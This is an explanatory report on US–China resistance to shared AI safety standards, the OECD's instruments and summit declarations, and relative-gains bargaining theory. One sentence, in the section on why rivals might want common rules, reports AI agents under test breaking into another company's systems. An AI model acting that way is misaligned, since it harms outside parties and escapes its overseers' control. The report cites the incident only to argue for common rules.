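# Geopolitical resistance to shared AI safety standards, and the OECD's role in securing compliance

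## What shared AI safety standards are and who sets them

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety standard is a requirement or method for testing, securing, documenting or limiting an AI system so that it does not cause serious harm. It is shared when several countries, or companies in several countries, accept it. These standards range from a few pages of principles to statutes with fines, and most have no legal force. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, is one of the main organisations that write them. Its 2019 AI Principles were the first AI standard agreed between governments.

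The United States belongs to the OECD and China does not, which matters because so much advanced AI comes from these two countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by a United Nations (UN) scientific panel that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%. A standard would miss most of that capacity without the United States, and leaving out China alone would miss more of it than all the remaining countries hold together.

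### Five kinds of text

Lawyers divide rules into hard law, which legislatures and governments enact and can enforce, and soft law, which states or companies accept without a legal duty to do so. Only the last of the five kinds of text in the table is hard law.

| Kind of text | Who usually writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | International organisations, governments, companies | Nobody in law; governments that accept them make a political commitment | Criticism, sometimes in a periodic review |
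| Political declaration | Heads of government or ministers, often at a summit | Nobody in law; the signatories give their word | Complaints from other signatories |
| Company code of conduct | Governments or industry groups | Companies that sign up, in reputation only | Bad publicity |
| Technical standard | Experts working in standards bodies | Nobody, until a contract or a law requires it | Loss of a certificate or a customer |
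| Law | Legislatures, and agencies using powers they hold | Everyone within its scope | Fines, orders, exclusion from the market |

A requirement that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release can illustrate all five. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Dangerous capabilities include helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

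Principles state safety requirements in very general terms. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the AI Principles, states that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk. The definition of "lifecycle" includes testing, listing "test, evaluate, verify and validate" among the phases and adding that the phases need not occur in order. The text does not specify which capabilities developers should test for or whether testing must be finished by release.

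A political declaration would turn the same idea into a joint statement, such as "we affirm that developers should test frontier models before releasing them". Leaders can agree on such a sentence in a few days because it leaves the details to others. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, adopted nine declarations when they met at Évian in France in June 2026. One of them, on protecting children online, included a commitment to safety by design without specifying how to engineer it.

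Codes of conduct are addressed directly to companies. The G7's October 2023 code, negotiated through the Hiroshima AI Process, offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*). *Hiroshima AI Process*, a reference page by the policy group CAIDP, lists the code's 11 actions, which include risk identification, public reporting and security controls. The code rests on a set of guiding principles. According to the National Law Review, one of these is that developers should take "appropriate measures" before and during deployment to identify, evaluate and mitigate risk. The code therefore establishes when developers should act but leaves each company to decide which measures are appropriate.

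A technical standard would specify which tasks to give the model, how many attempts to allow, what score indicates danger and what to record. The other texts leave these details out. Two laboratories that follow a good standard should get comparable results.

A law would make the test a condition of release and name an authority that can punish a company for skipping it. The best-known AI law is the European Union's AI Act. Its duties for systems it classes as high-risk include mandatory documentation and monitoring, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025). But even binding duties can be delayed, and in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months.

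A text's legal form does not determine how strict its requirements are. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary framework for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, and Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not directly mention testing. On testing, a company that took the voluntary Hiroshima code seriously would do more than the order calls for.

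### The OECD and its instruments

Twenty governments, including the United States, Canada and Turkey, signed the OECD's founding convention in Paris in December 1960. The convention's stated aims were economic growth, development and trade, and the OECD has since begun working on tax, corruption, education and digital policy. The OECD's *Members and partners* lists 38 current members. Știrile ProTV's *Cel mai important proiect al României după aderarea la NATO și UE* (2026) reports that Romania could complete its accession by the end of 2026.

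Ambassadors of the member countries sit on the OECD Council, which adopts the organisation's legal instruments. According to the OECD's *Organisational structure*, more than 300 committees and working groups prepare the material, with help from a secretariat of over 3,500 staff. Under the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), each member has one vote and the Council acts "by mutual agreement of all the Members", which in practice means consensus. A member can block a proposal it dislikes, or abstain, in which case the text applies only to the others. Requiring consensus slows drafting and makes the wording cautious, but governments have less reason to ignore a text because they could have blocked it.

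Three kinds of OECD instrument matter here, and the OECD defines them by their legal effect:

- A Decision is legally binding on every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it. One example controls the movement of waste across borders.
- A Recommendation is not legally binding. It expresses a political commitment, with an expectation that those who accept it "will do their best" to carry it out. The AI Principles take this form.
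- A convention is an international agreement that states negotiate within the OECD and that binds the states that join it, as any treaty does. The best known is the Anti-Bribery Convention, which obliges countries to punish the bribing of foreign officials.

Non-members can formally accept some of these instruments, and the OECD calls any state that has accepted one, member or not, an "Adherent". Ukraine, which hopes to become a member, completed its accession to the Anti-Bribery Convention on 4 December 2026. LB.ua's *Україна приєдналася до Антикорупційної конвенції ОЕСР* (2026) notes that parliament had passed a law the month before to align national legislation with it. Adhering to a Recommendation requires much less than this accession did.

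The OECD (2025) counts around 500 legal instruments since its creation, with 270 in force in June 2025, and says the vast majority are not binding. It also says countries implement them to a high degree, which it attributes to evidence, consensus and periodic review. This is the OECD's judgement of its own work, and it does not distinguish countries that changed their conduct because of an OECD text from countries that already complied with it.

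China is one of the OECD's five "Key Partners", along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Key Partners have no vote, but they join policy discussions in OECD bodies, answer its surveys and appear in its statistics. The OECD describes the purpose as "progressively bringing the Key Partners closer to OECD standards". Under its rules on partnerships, committees can invite Chinese officials as participants without asking the Council first. Full membership requires a unanimous invitation under the OECD convention, so any one member, including the United States, could refuse. China could still adhere to an OECD Recommendation without joining, as other non-members have done.

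### The other bodies

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part. It issues declarations and codes but cannot make law. The G20 is a wider group of large economies that includes China and the United States. In 2019 its leaders welcomed AI principles that drew on the OECD's.

The UN has the broadest membership, 193 states, so its members agree on few details. In July 2026 it held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Its 40-member scientific panel reported to that session but made no policy recommendations, because the panel's chairs feared that such advice would politicise the evidence. The consultations before the session drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity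 first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

Technical standards come mainly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work jointly on AI through national standards bodies. Their standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It made pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements are probably the closest current US federal practice comes to the testing requirement described above, but they depend on the companies' consent.

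Two newer groupings reflect the rivalry between the United States and China. The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on chip and AI supply chains, in December 2025, and 24 parties had signed its non-binding declaration by the end of June 2026. China has promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026.

### Adoption, compliance and the ways of joining up rules

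Imagine that Canada makes a rule: developers must test whether a frontier model can help someone produce a biological weapon.

Adoption is the formal acceptance of a text, as when the Canadian parliament passes the rule. Compliance is conduct that matches the rule, for whatever reason. A company that had already run this test for years would comply from the first day without changing its behaviour, so a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that a standard works. Verification is checking by someone other than the party concerned, such as when a government laboratory repeats the test on the model instead of relying on the company's summary.

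Suppose Japan wants a similar safeguard. It could enact the same test with the same pass mark. This is harmonisation, making the rules of different jurisdictions the same or nearly so. Japan could instead write its own rule requiring a longer report, but design the form so companies can reuse their Canadian test results. This is interoperability, where the rules differ but work done for one counts towards the other. Under mutual recognition, Japan would go further and accept a Canadian certificate in place of its own test, and Canada would accept a Japanese one.

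The literature does not always distinguish harmonisation from interoperability. Faveri and colleagues use both terms for much the same goal, a simpler set of rules, and their "regulatory interoperability" includes several countries writing the same standard into their laws. The difference matters in practice to rival countries because harmonisation requires a government to give up its own wording, perhaps for a competitor's, and interoperability does not.

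### Why rivals might want common standards

Some harms from AI can cross borders. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). An agent that can reach an outside network over the internet can in principle reach one in another country, whose rules, however strict, would not have governed the test. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) cautions that nobody can yet confidently estimate the probability or severity of many emerging AI risks. The case for common rules therefore rests more on what such systems could do than on a long record of damage.

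Competition also gives each developer a reason to skimp on safety. The UN panel found that the length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, a company that holds back a finished model for 30 days of testing loses between a seventh and a quarter of a doubling to a rival that skips the tests. If both must test, their relative position stays the same. The EU warned the Geneva meeting against such a race to the bottom. But a common rule removes the pressure only if each side believes the other is following it.

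Another reason to share standards is the cost of duplicate rules. Faveri and colleagues point to datasets of more than 200 US state and federal laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 AI-related international standards, and they describe firms that do not know which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the study, and a large multinational has an obvious interest in fewer and simpler rules. But duplicate rules also burden small firms, which have fewer lawyers, and inconsistent rules let companies choose the most lenient regulator. Between the United States and China, this is likely the weakest of the three reasons, because duplicate rules cost a firm money only if it sells in both markets.

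## Which AI agreements the United States and China have signed or declined

The record since 2023 gives only limited support to the view that shared AI standards are scarce because China refuses any accord led by a rival. Accords are texts that governments agree to, usually without legal force. China signed accords led by the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and France, all American allies. It apparently stayed out of one US-led accord, but US leadership may not have been the reason, because that accord concerned military AI. The United States has also declined texts led by its own allies, France in 2025 and Spain in 2026.

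| Date | Text | Led by | Content | Legal force | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Call to Action, The Hague | Netherlands, South Korea | Responsible military use of AI | None | Signed | Signed |
| Feb 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | United States | Good practice for armed forces | None | Not known to have endorsed | Led |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | United Kingdom | Risks of frontier AI | None | Signed | Signed |
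| Mar 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution | United States | Safe and trustworthy AI for development | None | Accepted without a vote (unconfirmed) | Led |
| Jul 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution | China | Help for poorer countries in building AI capacity | None | Led | Accepted without a vote (unconfirmed) |
| Sep 2024 | Blueprint for Action, Seoul | South Korea | Military AI, including nuclear decisions | None | Declined | Signed |
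| Feb 2025 | Paris statement | France, India | Open, inclusive and ethical AI | None | Signed | Declined |
| Feb 2026 | Pathways to Action, A Coruña | Spain | Practical steps for military AI | None | Declined | Declined |
| Feb 2026 | General Assembly vote on the UN scientific panel | UN | Membership of the panel | Fills a UN body; no duties for states | In favour (unconfirmed) | Against (unconfirmed) |
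| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | India | Sharing the benefits of trustworthy AI | None | Signed | Signed |
| Jul 2026 | APEC ministers' statement | China, as host | AI policy | None | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The United States and China both belong to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), but membership alone does not establish that either government endorsed the ministers' wording on AI. A UN resolution that passes without a vote is also weaker evidence than a signature, because it shows only that no country objected strongly enough to force a vote. The argument below therefore relies on the six summit texts and the US declaration.

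### What counts as refusing

A government can refuse an agreement by staying away from the meeting or by attending without signing. It can also sign only if the text creates no legal duty, or sign and then fail to do what it promised.

China has taken part in summits and then declined to endorse their outcomes. It sent a delegation to Seoul in 2024 and joined the ministerial dialogue before choosing not to support the outcome, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). At A Coruña in 2026, its delegation, led by a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, explained Chinese policy at some length but again did not sign. The United States also took part in the Paris summit but declined to sign its statement.

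No summit text was binding, so the summits do not show whether either power would refuse a binding agreement. A 2025 UN vote is somewhat better evidence. The General Assembly passed Resolution 80/23, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained. China and the United States therefore did not support even a non-binding resolution, so it seems unlikely that they would have accepted a treaty on the same subject.

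None of the three military texts creates a body to check whether signatories carry out what they signed. A government can also act on a text it has not signed. In its official account of its position at A Coruña, China commits itself to international humanitarian law, human control of weapons and transparency about its policies. The text it declined contains much the same provisions on humanitarian law and human control, and encourages some sharing of information.

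### The military summits

The three military summits were all part of the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. They show most clearly how the US and Chinese positions changed, because the subject stayed the same while the texts became more detailed.

The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, drew some 2,000 delegates, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states behind the resulting Call to Action, among them every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Reuters, in the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, put the number above 60 and named both the United States and China as signatories.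 (A later Reuters report has China staying out in 2023 as well, but this looks like an error, since RSIS also lists China as an endorser.)

The call required so little of its signatories that a government that already had a strategy for military AI could sign without changing anything. Seven of the 25 points in REAIM (2023) begin with "We recognise", and in one the signatories concede that they cannot fully anticipate the effects of military AI. The recommendations invite states to develop national frameworks, fund training and exchange lessons.

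At The Hague, China recommended working through the UN, while the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI* describes it as a set of non-binding guidelines. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, which contained 10 measures, and its supporters were planning three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists Libya, Malawi and Singapore among the endorsers, so the declaration had some reach beyond U.S. treaty allies.

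The United States supported the Blueprint for Action at the September 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul, but China did not. Over 90 states attended and 61 supported the document, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Lee reports in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that government representatives described the blueprint as more "action-oriented" than its predecessor.

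The full text, in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), contains at least two additions that could have deterred China. It calls for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, and it acknowledges the US Political Declaration in a list of related initiatives. But China also declined the 2026 A Coruña text, which contains neither passage. If either passage was the obstacle in Seoul, China must have had a different reason for declining in 2026.

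The A Coruña document, Pathways to Action, is the most practical of the three. REAIM (2026) asks governments to carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, train personnel before operational use, keep audit trails and report incidents. It also suggests that states share their methods for assessing risk and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. But the wording leaves states plenty of room to opt out, since they need to share information only "where consistent with national security" and need only consider the crisis arrangements.

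Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 signatories later that month. By July, the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had grown to 45 but still did not include the United States or China. It did include France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, which all have nuclear weapons, so having them did not by itself prevent a government from signing.

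Neither the United States nor China appears to have explained why it refused to sign the declaration at A Coruña. Reuters' report includes no reason from either government. *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, relays an account in which the Chinese foreign ministry calls for a larger UN role and for states to stop seeking "absolute military advantage". The account does not mention the decision not to sign.

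Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. These comments are about the summit as a whole, so it is unclear how far they apply to the United States or China.

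According to Geopolitechs' summary, Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run *Beijing Daily*, wrote that China objected to vague principles and to the lack of anything to offset the lead of countries that adopted military AI early, while the United States was protecting its freedom to deploy. The first objection fits the record badly, because China signed the much vaguer text of 2023. Jin also describes the United States as refusing "binding" rules, which the A Coruña text did not contain. His article is better evidence of how Chinese media presented the decision than of why either government made it.

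RSIS notes that the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI and meant them to carry REAIM's ideas to more states. It therefore calls it misleading to suggest that states could simply have moved the discussion to the UN, where China had wanted it since 2023.

### The civil summits

China has signed all three of the civil summit texts in the table. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). The declaration recognised the risks of frontier AI and the need for governments to work together on them. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, said Beijing was ready to increase collaboration and help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on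 artificial intelligence safety* (2023). China signed alongside the United States at a summit hosted by a close American ally, which suggests that it does not generally refuse to join agreements its rivals organise.

The Paris statement of February 2025 had a broader agenda and less about safety. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed it, including China, but that the United States and the United Kingdom did not. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, including bodies such as the African Union Commission. The signatories called for stronger AI governance through a "global dialogue" and warned against market concentration. Military use cannot explain the American refusal, because the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025)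 opens with a note limiting the statement to civil applications.

Vice President JD Vance came closest to giving an American reason for not signing when he warned the Paris summit that heavy regulation could stifle the AI industry. He was arguing against heavy regulation in general, and the summit statement imposed no rules. But the statement did endorse more international governance, and the new administration may have objected to that direction as much as to the contents.

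A year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations initially endorsed it. The total later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), which lists respect for national sovereignty among the declaration's themes. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes that the text appeared a day later than expected. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

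### Which factor fits the record

Which country led an agreement explains little about whether the United States or China signed it. China signed the text of the 2023 military summit, which South Korea co-hosted, but declined the text of the 2024 summit, which South Korea hosted. The United States declined the text of a French summit that India co-organised, then signed an Indian text a year later. If "rival" means only the United States, the claim about China rests on a single case, the Political Declaration, which was both American-led and about military AI.

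The agreements differed in how demanding they were but not in legal force, so legal force cannot explain why the two countries signed some and declined others. In the military series, support fell as the texts became more demanding. Both countries signed in 2023, only one in 2024 and neither in 2026. This pattern fits China's conduct fairly well, but it does not explain why the United States signed in Seoul and then declined the less demanding Paris statement.

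The distinction between civil and military texts fits China's decisions better than those of the United States. China signed all three civil summit texts in the table but only one of the three military ones, while the United States signed two of each. US decisions fit the change of president better. The United States signed all three summit texts from Joe Biden's presidency, when it also launched its own military declaration, but only one of the three from Donald Trump's second term. A change of leader cannot explain China's shifts, since Xi Jinping was in power throughout.

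Both powers declined the A Coruña text on 5 February 2026 and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration 16 days later. This is probably the most informative comparison, because neither government had changed and relations between them can hardly have changed much in two weeks. The A Coruña text was military and fairly specific, while the New Delhi Declaration was civil and vague. The content of a text therefore seems to matter to both powers, even if the administration also matters in the American case. However, the hosts also differed, and Washington was in a dispute with European governments over Greenland at the time, which may have made a Spanish-led text harder to sign than an Indian one.

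This record does not show whether military subjects or specific demands did more to deter the United States and China. Finding out would require a detailed civilian agreement, such as one requiring developers to test frontier models, and no summit has offered them one.

There are also very few cases. Each country declined two of the six summit texts. Both texts that China declined were military, but two texts picked at random would both be military one time in five, because three of the 15 possible pairs contain only military texts. The chance is the same that both American refusals would fall among the three texts of the Trump period. A single new signature or refusal could change the apparent pattern for either country.

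The signatures are also weak evidence because signing committed governments to so little. China is on the New Delhi list that India's Ministry of External Affairs published, and so are Cuba, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. A text that all of these governments could endorse is unlikely to have required much of any of them. Refusing a vague text may be more informative than signing one, since a government that declines gives up an easy show of goodwill. If so, the American refusal in Paris and the Chinese refusal in Seoul are better evidence of what the two governments object to than their joint endorsement in New Delhi is of what they would accept.

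## Refusal because a shared standard would favour the rival

The United States and China both declined the fairly specific A Coruña text but endorsed the vague New Delhi Declaration. One possible reason is that specific rules help some countries more than others. A government might then reject a safety standard that would leave it better off, because the standard would help its rival even more. The argument has four steps:

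1. Leadership in AI brings lasting military and economic power.
2. A common standard burdens or helps the parties unequally.
3. Governments care how much they gain compared with a rival, as well as how much they gain in total.
4. The government that expects to come off worse therefore refuses.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme version of the claim about lasting power, the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI systems to take over AI research eventually. The leading country's systems would then improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead would keep growing until that country could easily disable its opponents' defences. But the argument for refusal works even if governments only expect a lead to be useful for some years, and Trump and Xi both talk as though they do. Trump has repeatedly said that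 the nation that leads in AI "wins", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). In 2018, Xi urged China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, as Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

The same standard can burden countries unequally because American and Chinese developers work differently. The Associated Press describes US companies as using the best chips to pursue the most advanced models and mostly keeping those models closed, while China pursues wide adoption of cheaper open models, which others can download and run. A rule requiring months of extra tests for models above a certain level of capability would probably slow American companies first, while a ban on releasing capable models openly would burden Chinese companies more.

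The idea that states compare gains comes from realism, a school of international relations that starts from the absence of any authority above states. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argued that other theorists had underestimated how much this absence discourages cooperation. A state may turn down a large gain if its partner would gain more, because the partner could later become a threat. Scholars dispute how often this happens. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal, Grieco criticises Snidal's model for ruling out the problem by assumption and Powell's for omitting some reasons why states care about relative gains.

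### Cheating and disagreement over terms

Suppose the United States and China agreed to test every frontier model before release. If each could gain by skipping the tests, whatever the other did, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would skip the tests, leaving both worse off than if they had kept the agreement. The obstacle is cheating, and the usual remedies are inspection and retaliation.

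In a coordination problem with unequal shares, both sides want a single standard, and neither would gain by abandoning it once the other had adopted it. But they disagree on which standard to have, and they have to bargain over that. Inspectors would not help, since neither side wants to cheat.

Krasner (1991), in "Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier", argues that disputes over international communications were mostly of this second type. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no party can do better without another doing worse, and there are usually many such outcomes. States dividing up the radio spectrum agreed that having no rules would be bad for all of them. Before the 1970s they had little to dispute beyond how to avoid that result, but new technologies then sharpened the disputes by changing who had power and what each state wanted. Krasner finds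 that bargaining power mostly decided who won. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, no international rules developed and the stronger states did as they pleased.

If AI follows the same pattern, the United States has little reason to compromise while its lead over China is large, and more reason if China catches up. Improving the wording of a standard would make less difference than many advocates of common standards hope.

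Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the two problems should not be treated as alternatives, because in nearly every agreement states must first settle the terms and then make sure that everyone keeps them. This seems right for AI testing. The two governments would have to choose the tests before they faced the question of cheating, including the American claim that nobody could verify Chinese pledges.

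### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how relative gains can lead to refusal. With no standard, the United States and China each get 1. A US-written standard gives the United States 4 and China 2. A neutral standard gives each country 3.

If China cared only about its own payoff, it would accept either standard. Suppose instead that it values an outcome at its own payoff minus *k* times the American payoff, where *k* measures how much it minds an American gain. No standard is then worth 1 − *k* to China, the US text 2 − 4*k*, and the neutral text 3 − 3*k*.

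China joins the US text only if 2 − 4*k* > 1 − *k*, which simplifies to *k* < 1/3. It joins the neutral text if 3 − 3*k* > 1 − *k*, which is true whenever *k* < 1.

| Value of *k* | No standard | US text | Neutral text | What China would join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Either text |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.25 | Either text |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Only the neutral text |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Neither (it gains nothing from the neutral text) |

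At *k* = 1/2, China refuses a standard that would double its own payoff, because the same standard would quadruple the American one.

However, the example does not explain why there would be no agreement at all. If *k* is between 1/3 and 1 for both countries, China rejects the US text, but both prefer the neutral text to no agreement. They might still fail to agree because one side has a *k* of 1 or higher, or because the United States holds out for its own text, thinking China will eventually give in.

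The thresholds also depend on the formula. Grieco subtracts *k* times the gap between the two payoffs, rather than *k* times the rival's whole payoff. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, criticises him for ignoring the status quo. A state may resent its partner's larger gain and still sign if the alternative is worse. If China used Grieco's formula but compared each text with having no standard, as Lieshout recommends, it would join the US text whenever *k* < 1/2 and always join the neutral one. The general pattern is the same, but China refuses less readily.

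### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is compensation. The United States could write the standard and give China one unit of its gain, so that each would gain 3 instead of the United States gaining 4 and China 2. Fearon argues that relative gains block a deal only if the states cannot promise not to use an advantage from the deal to extract more later, and also cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance between them.

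The first condition plausibly holds for AI. Some American supporters of racing say openly that the United States should secure a decisive lead and then offer China a deal; Amadori and colleagues quote one of them, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to avoid any agreement that widened the American lead. The second condition is more doubtful, because Washington controls access to chips and could in principle ease it if China accepted a safety standard.

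The example also treats the agreement as a single decision with known payoffs. In practice, neither government knows the other's *k*, so each can gain by exaggerating. China could overstate its resentment of a US-written text to get a neutral one, and the United States could claim it would rather have no standard than a neutral one.

Governments may also bargain harder when they expect an agreement to last. Fearon uses this to explain the early Cold War arms race, a long and costly standoff between superpowers that expected to deal with each other for decades. On his reading, both may have wanted to end the race but been unable to agree on the terms. Similarly, governments have more reason to hold out over a standard that would shape the AI industry for decades than over a summit declaration that may be forgotten in a year. States are usually discouraged from holding out by the risk that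 others will go ahead without them, but Fearon notes that this risk is a weaker deterrent for states whose participation is essential. A frontier AI standard could hardly work if either the United States or China stayed out.

Finally, the example treats each country as a single actor, but US chip policy alone involves at least two departments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the policy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

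### Chip controls and China's charge of containment

US export controls are probably the best evidence that a government weighs relative gains in AI, because they cost American companies money. Abiri reports that new restrictions on China cost the chipmaker Nvidia about $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025.

The Biden administration tightened the controls in December 2024 to limit China's ability to make advanced chips for military use. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the government never enforced it. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in November 2026 and replaced it with narrower controls, which also cover computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

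According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for some US-based companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to this list and quotes the rule's stated purpose of stopping foreign actors from using American computing power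 to "threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, one day before Bessent described an agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military AI decisions. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

The controls suggest that the American *k* is above zero but below 1. A government with a *k* of 1 would forbid any sale that benefited both countries equally, but Washington still licenses H200 sales to China. Bessent says China has ordered few of them while it builds its own chip industry. This may mean China also weighs relative gains, but it could equally reflect a fear of depending on a supplier that might cut it off.

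China argues that such restrictions use security as a pretext for holding it back. In July 2026 Xi condemned "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI and putting one's own security above that of others (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). China's UN ambassador had already made this complaint in 2023, telling the Security Council that "a certain developed country" sought "technological hegemony" and was obstructing others' technological development (quoted in Abiri).

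The suspicion extends to American safety proposals. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development on safety grounds and for cooperation with China. He also argued for keeping the chip restrictions so that China would progress more slowly. The state-run *Global Times* said his remarks were "packed with containment provisions", according to the Associated Press. The newspaper's language was hostile, but the essay did combine a safety proposal with a plan to hold China back. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after Washington showed that the safety rules were "equally effective for its own model companies", which is close to a demand that any standard burden both sides equally.

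It is hard to tell how much American controls cause China to refuse agreements. China signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations while the controls were already in force, so the controls do not prevent every signature. A government that wanted no limits on its AI industry could also use the charge of containment as an excuse. Still, the controls make that charge easier to believe and make it harder for an American negotiator to argue that a safety rule with unequal effects is only about safety.

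### The claim that restraint would hand China the lead

American officials make the opposite complaint. Trump has said that regulating AI could allow China to overtake the United States, and his adviser David Sacks has warned against handing "the whole ball game to China". Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation".

This argument is stronger against an American rule than against a shared one, which would slow both countries' companies. Opponents of a shared standard must also argue that China would cheat or that the standard would burden American companies more. The second claim is reasonable for some standards. For example, a cap on the capability of new models would stop the leader first and let the follower catch up to the cap. A requirement to test models and publish the results would favour the follower much less.

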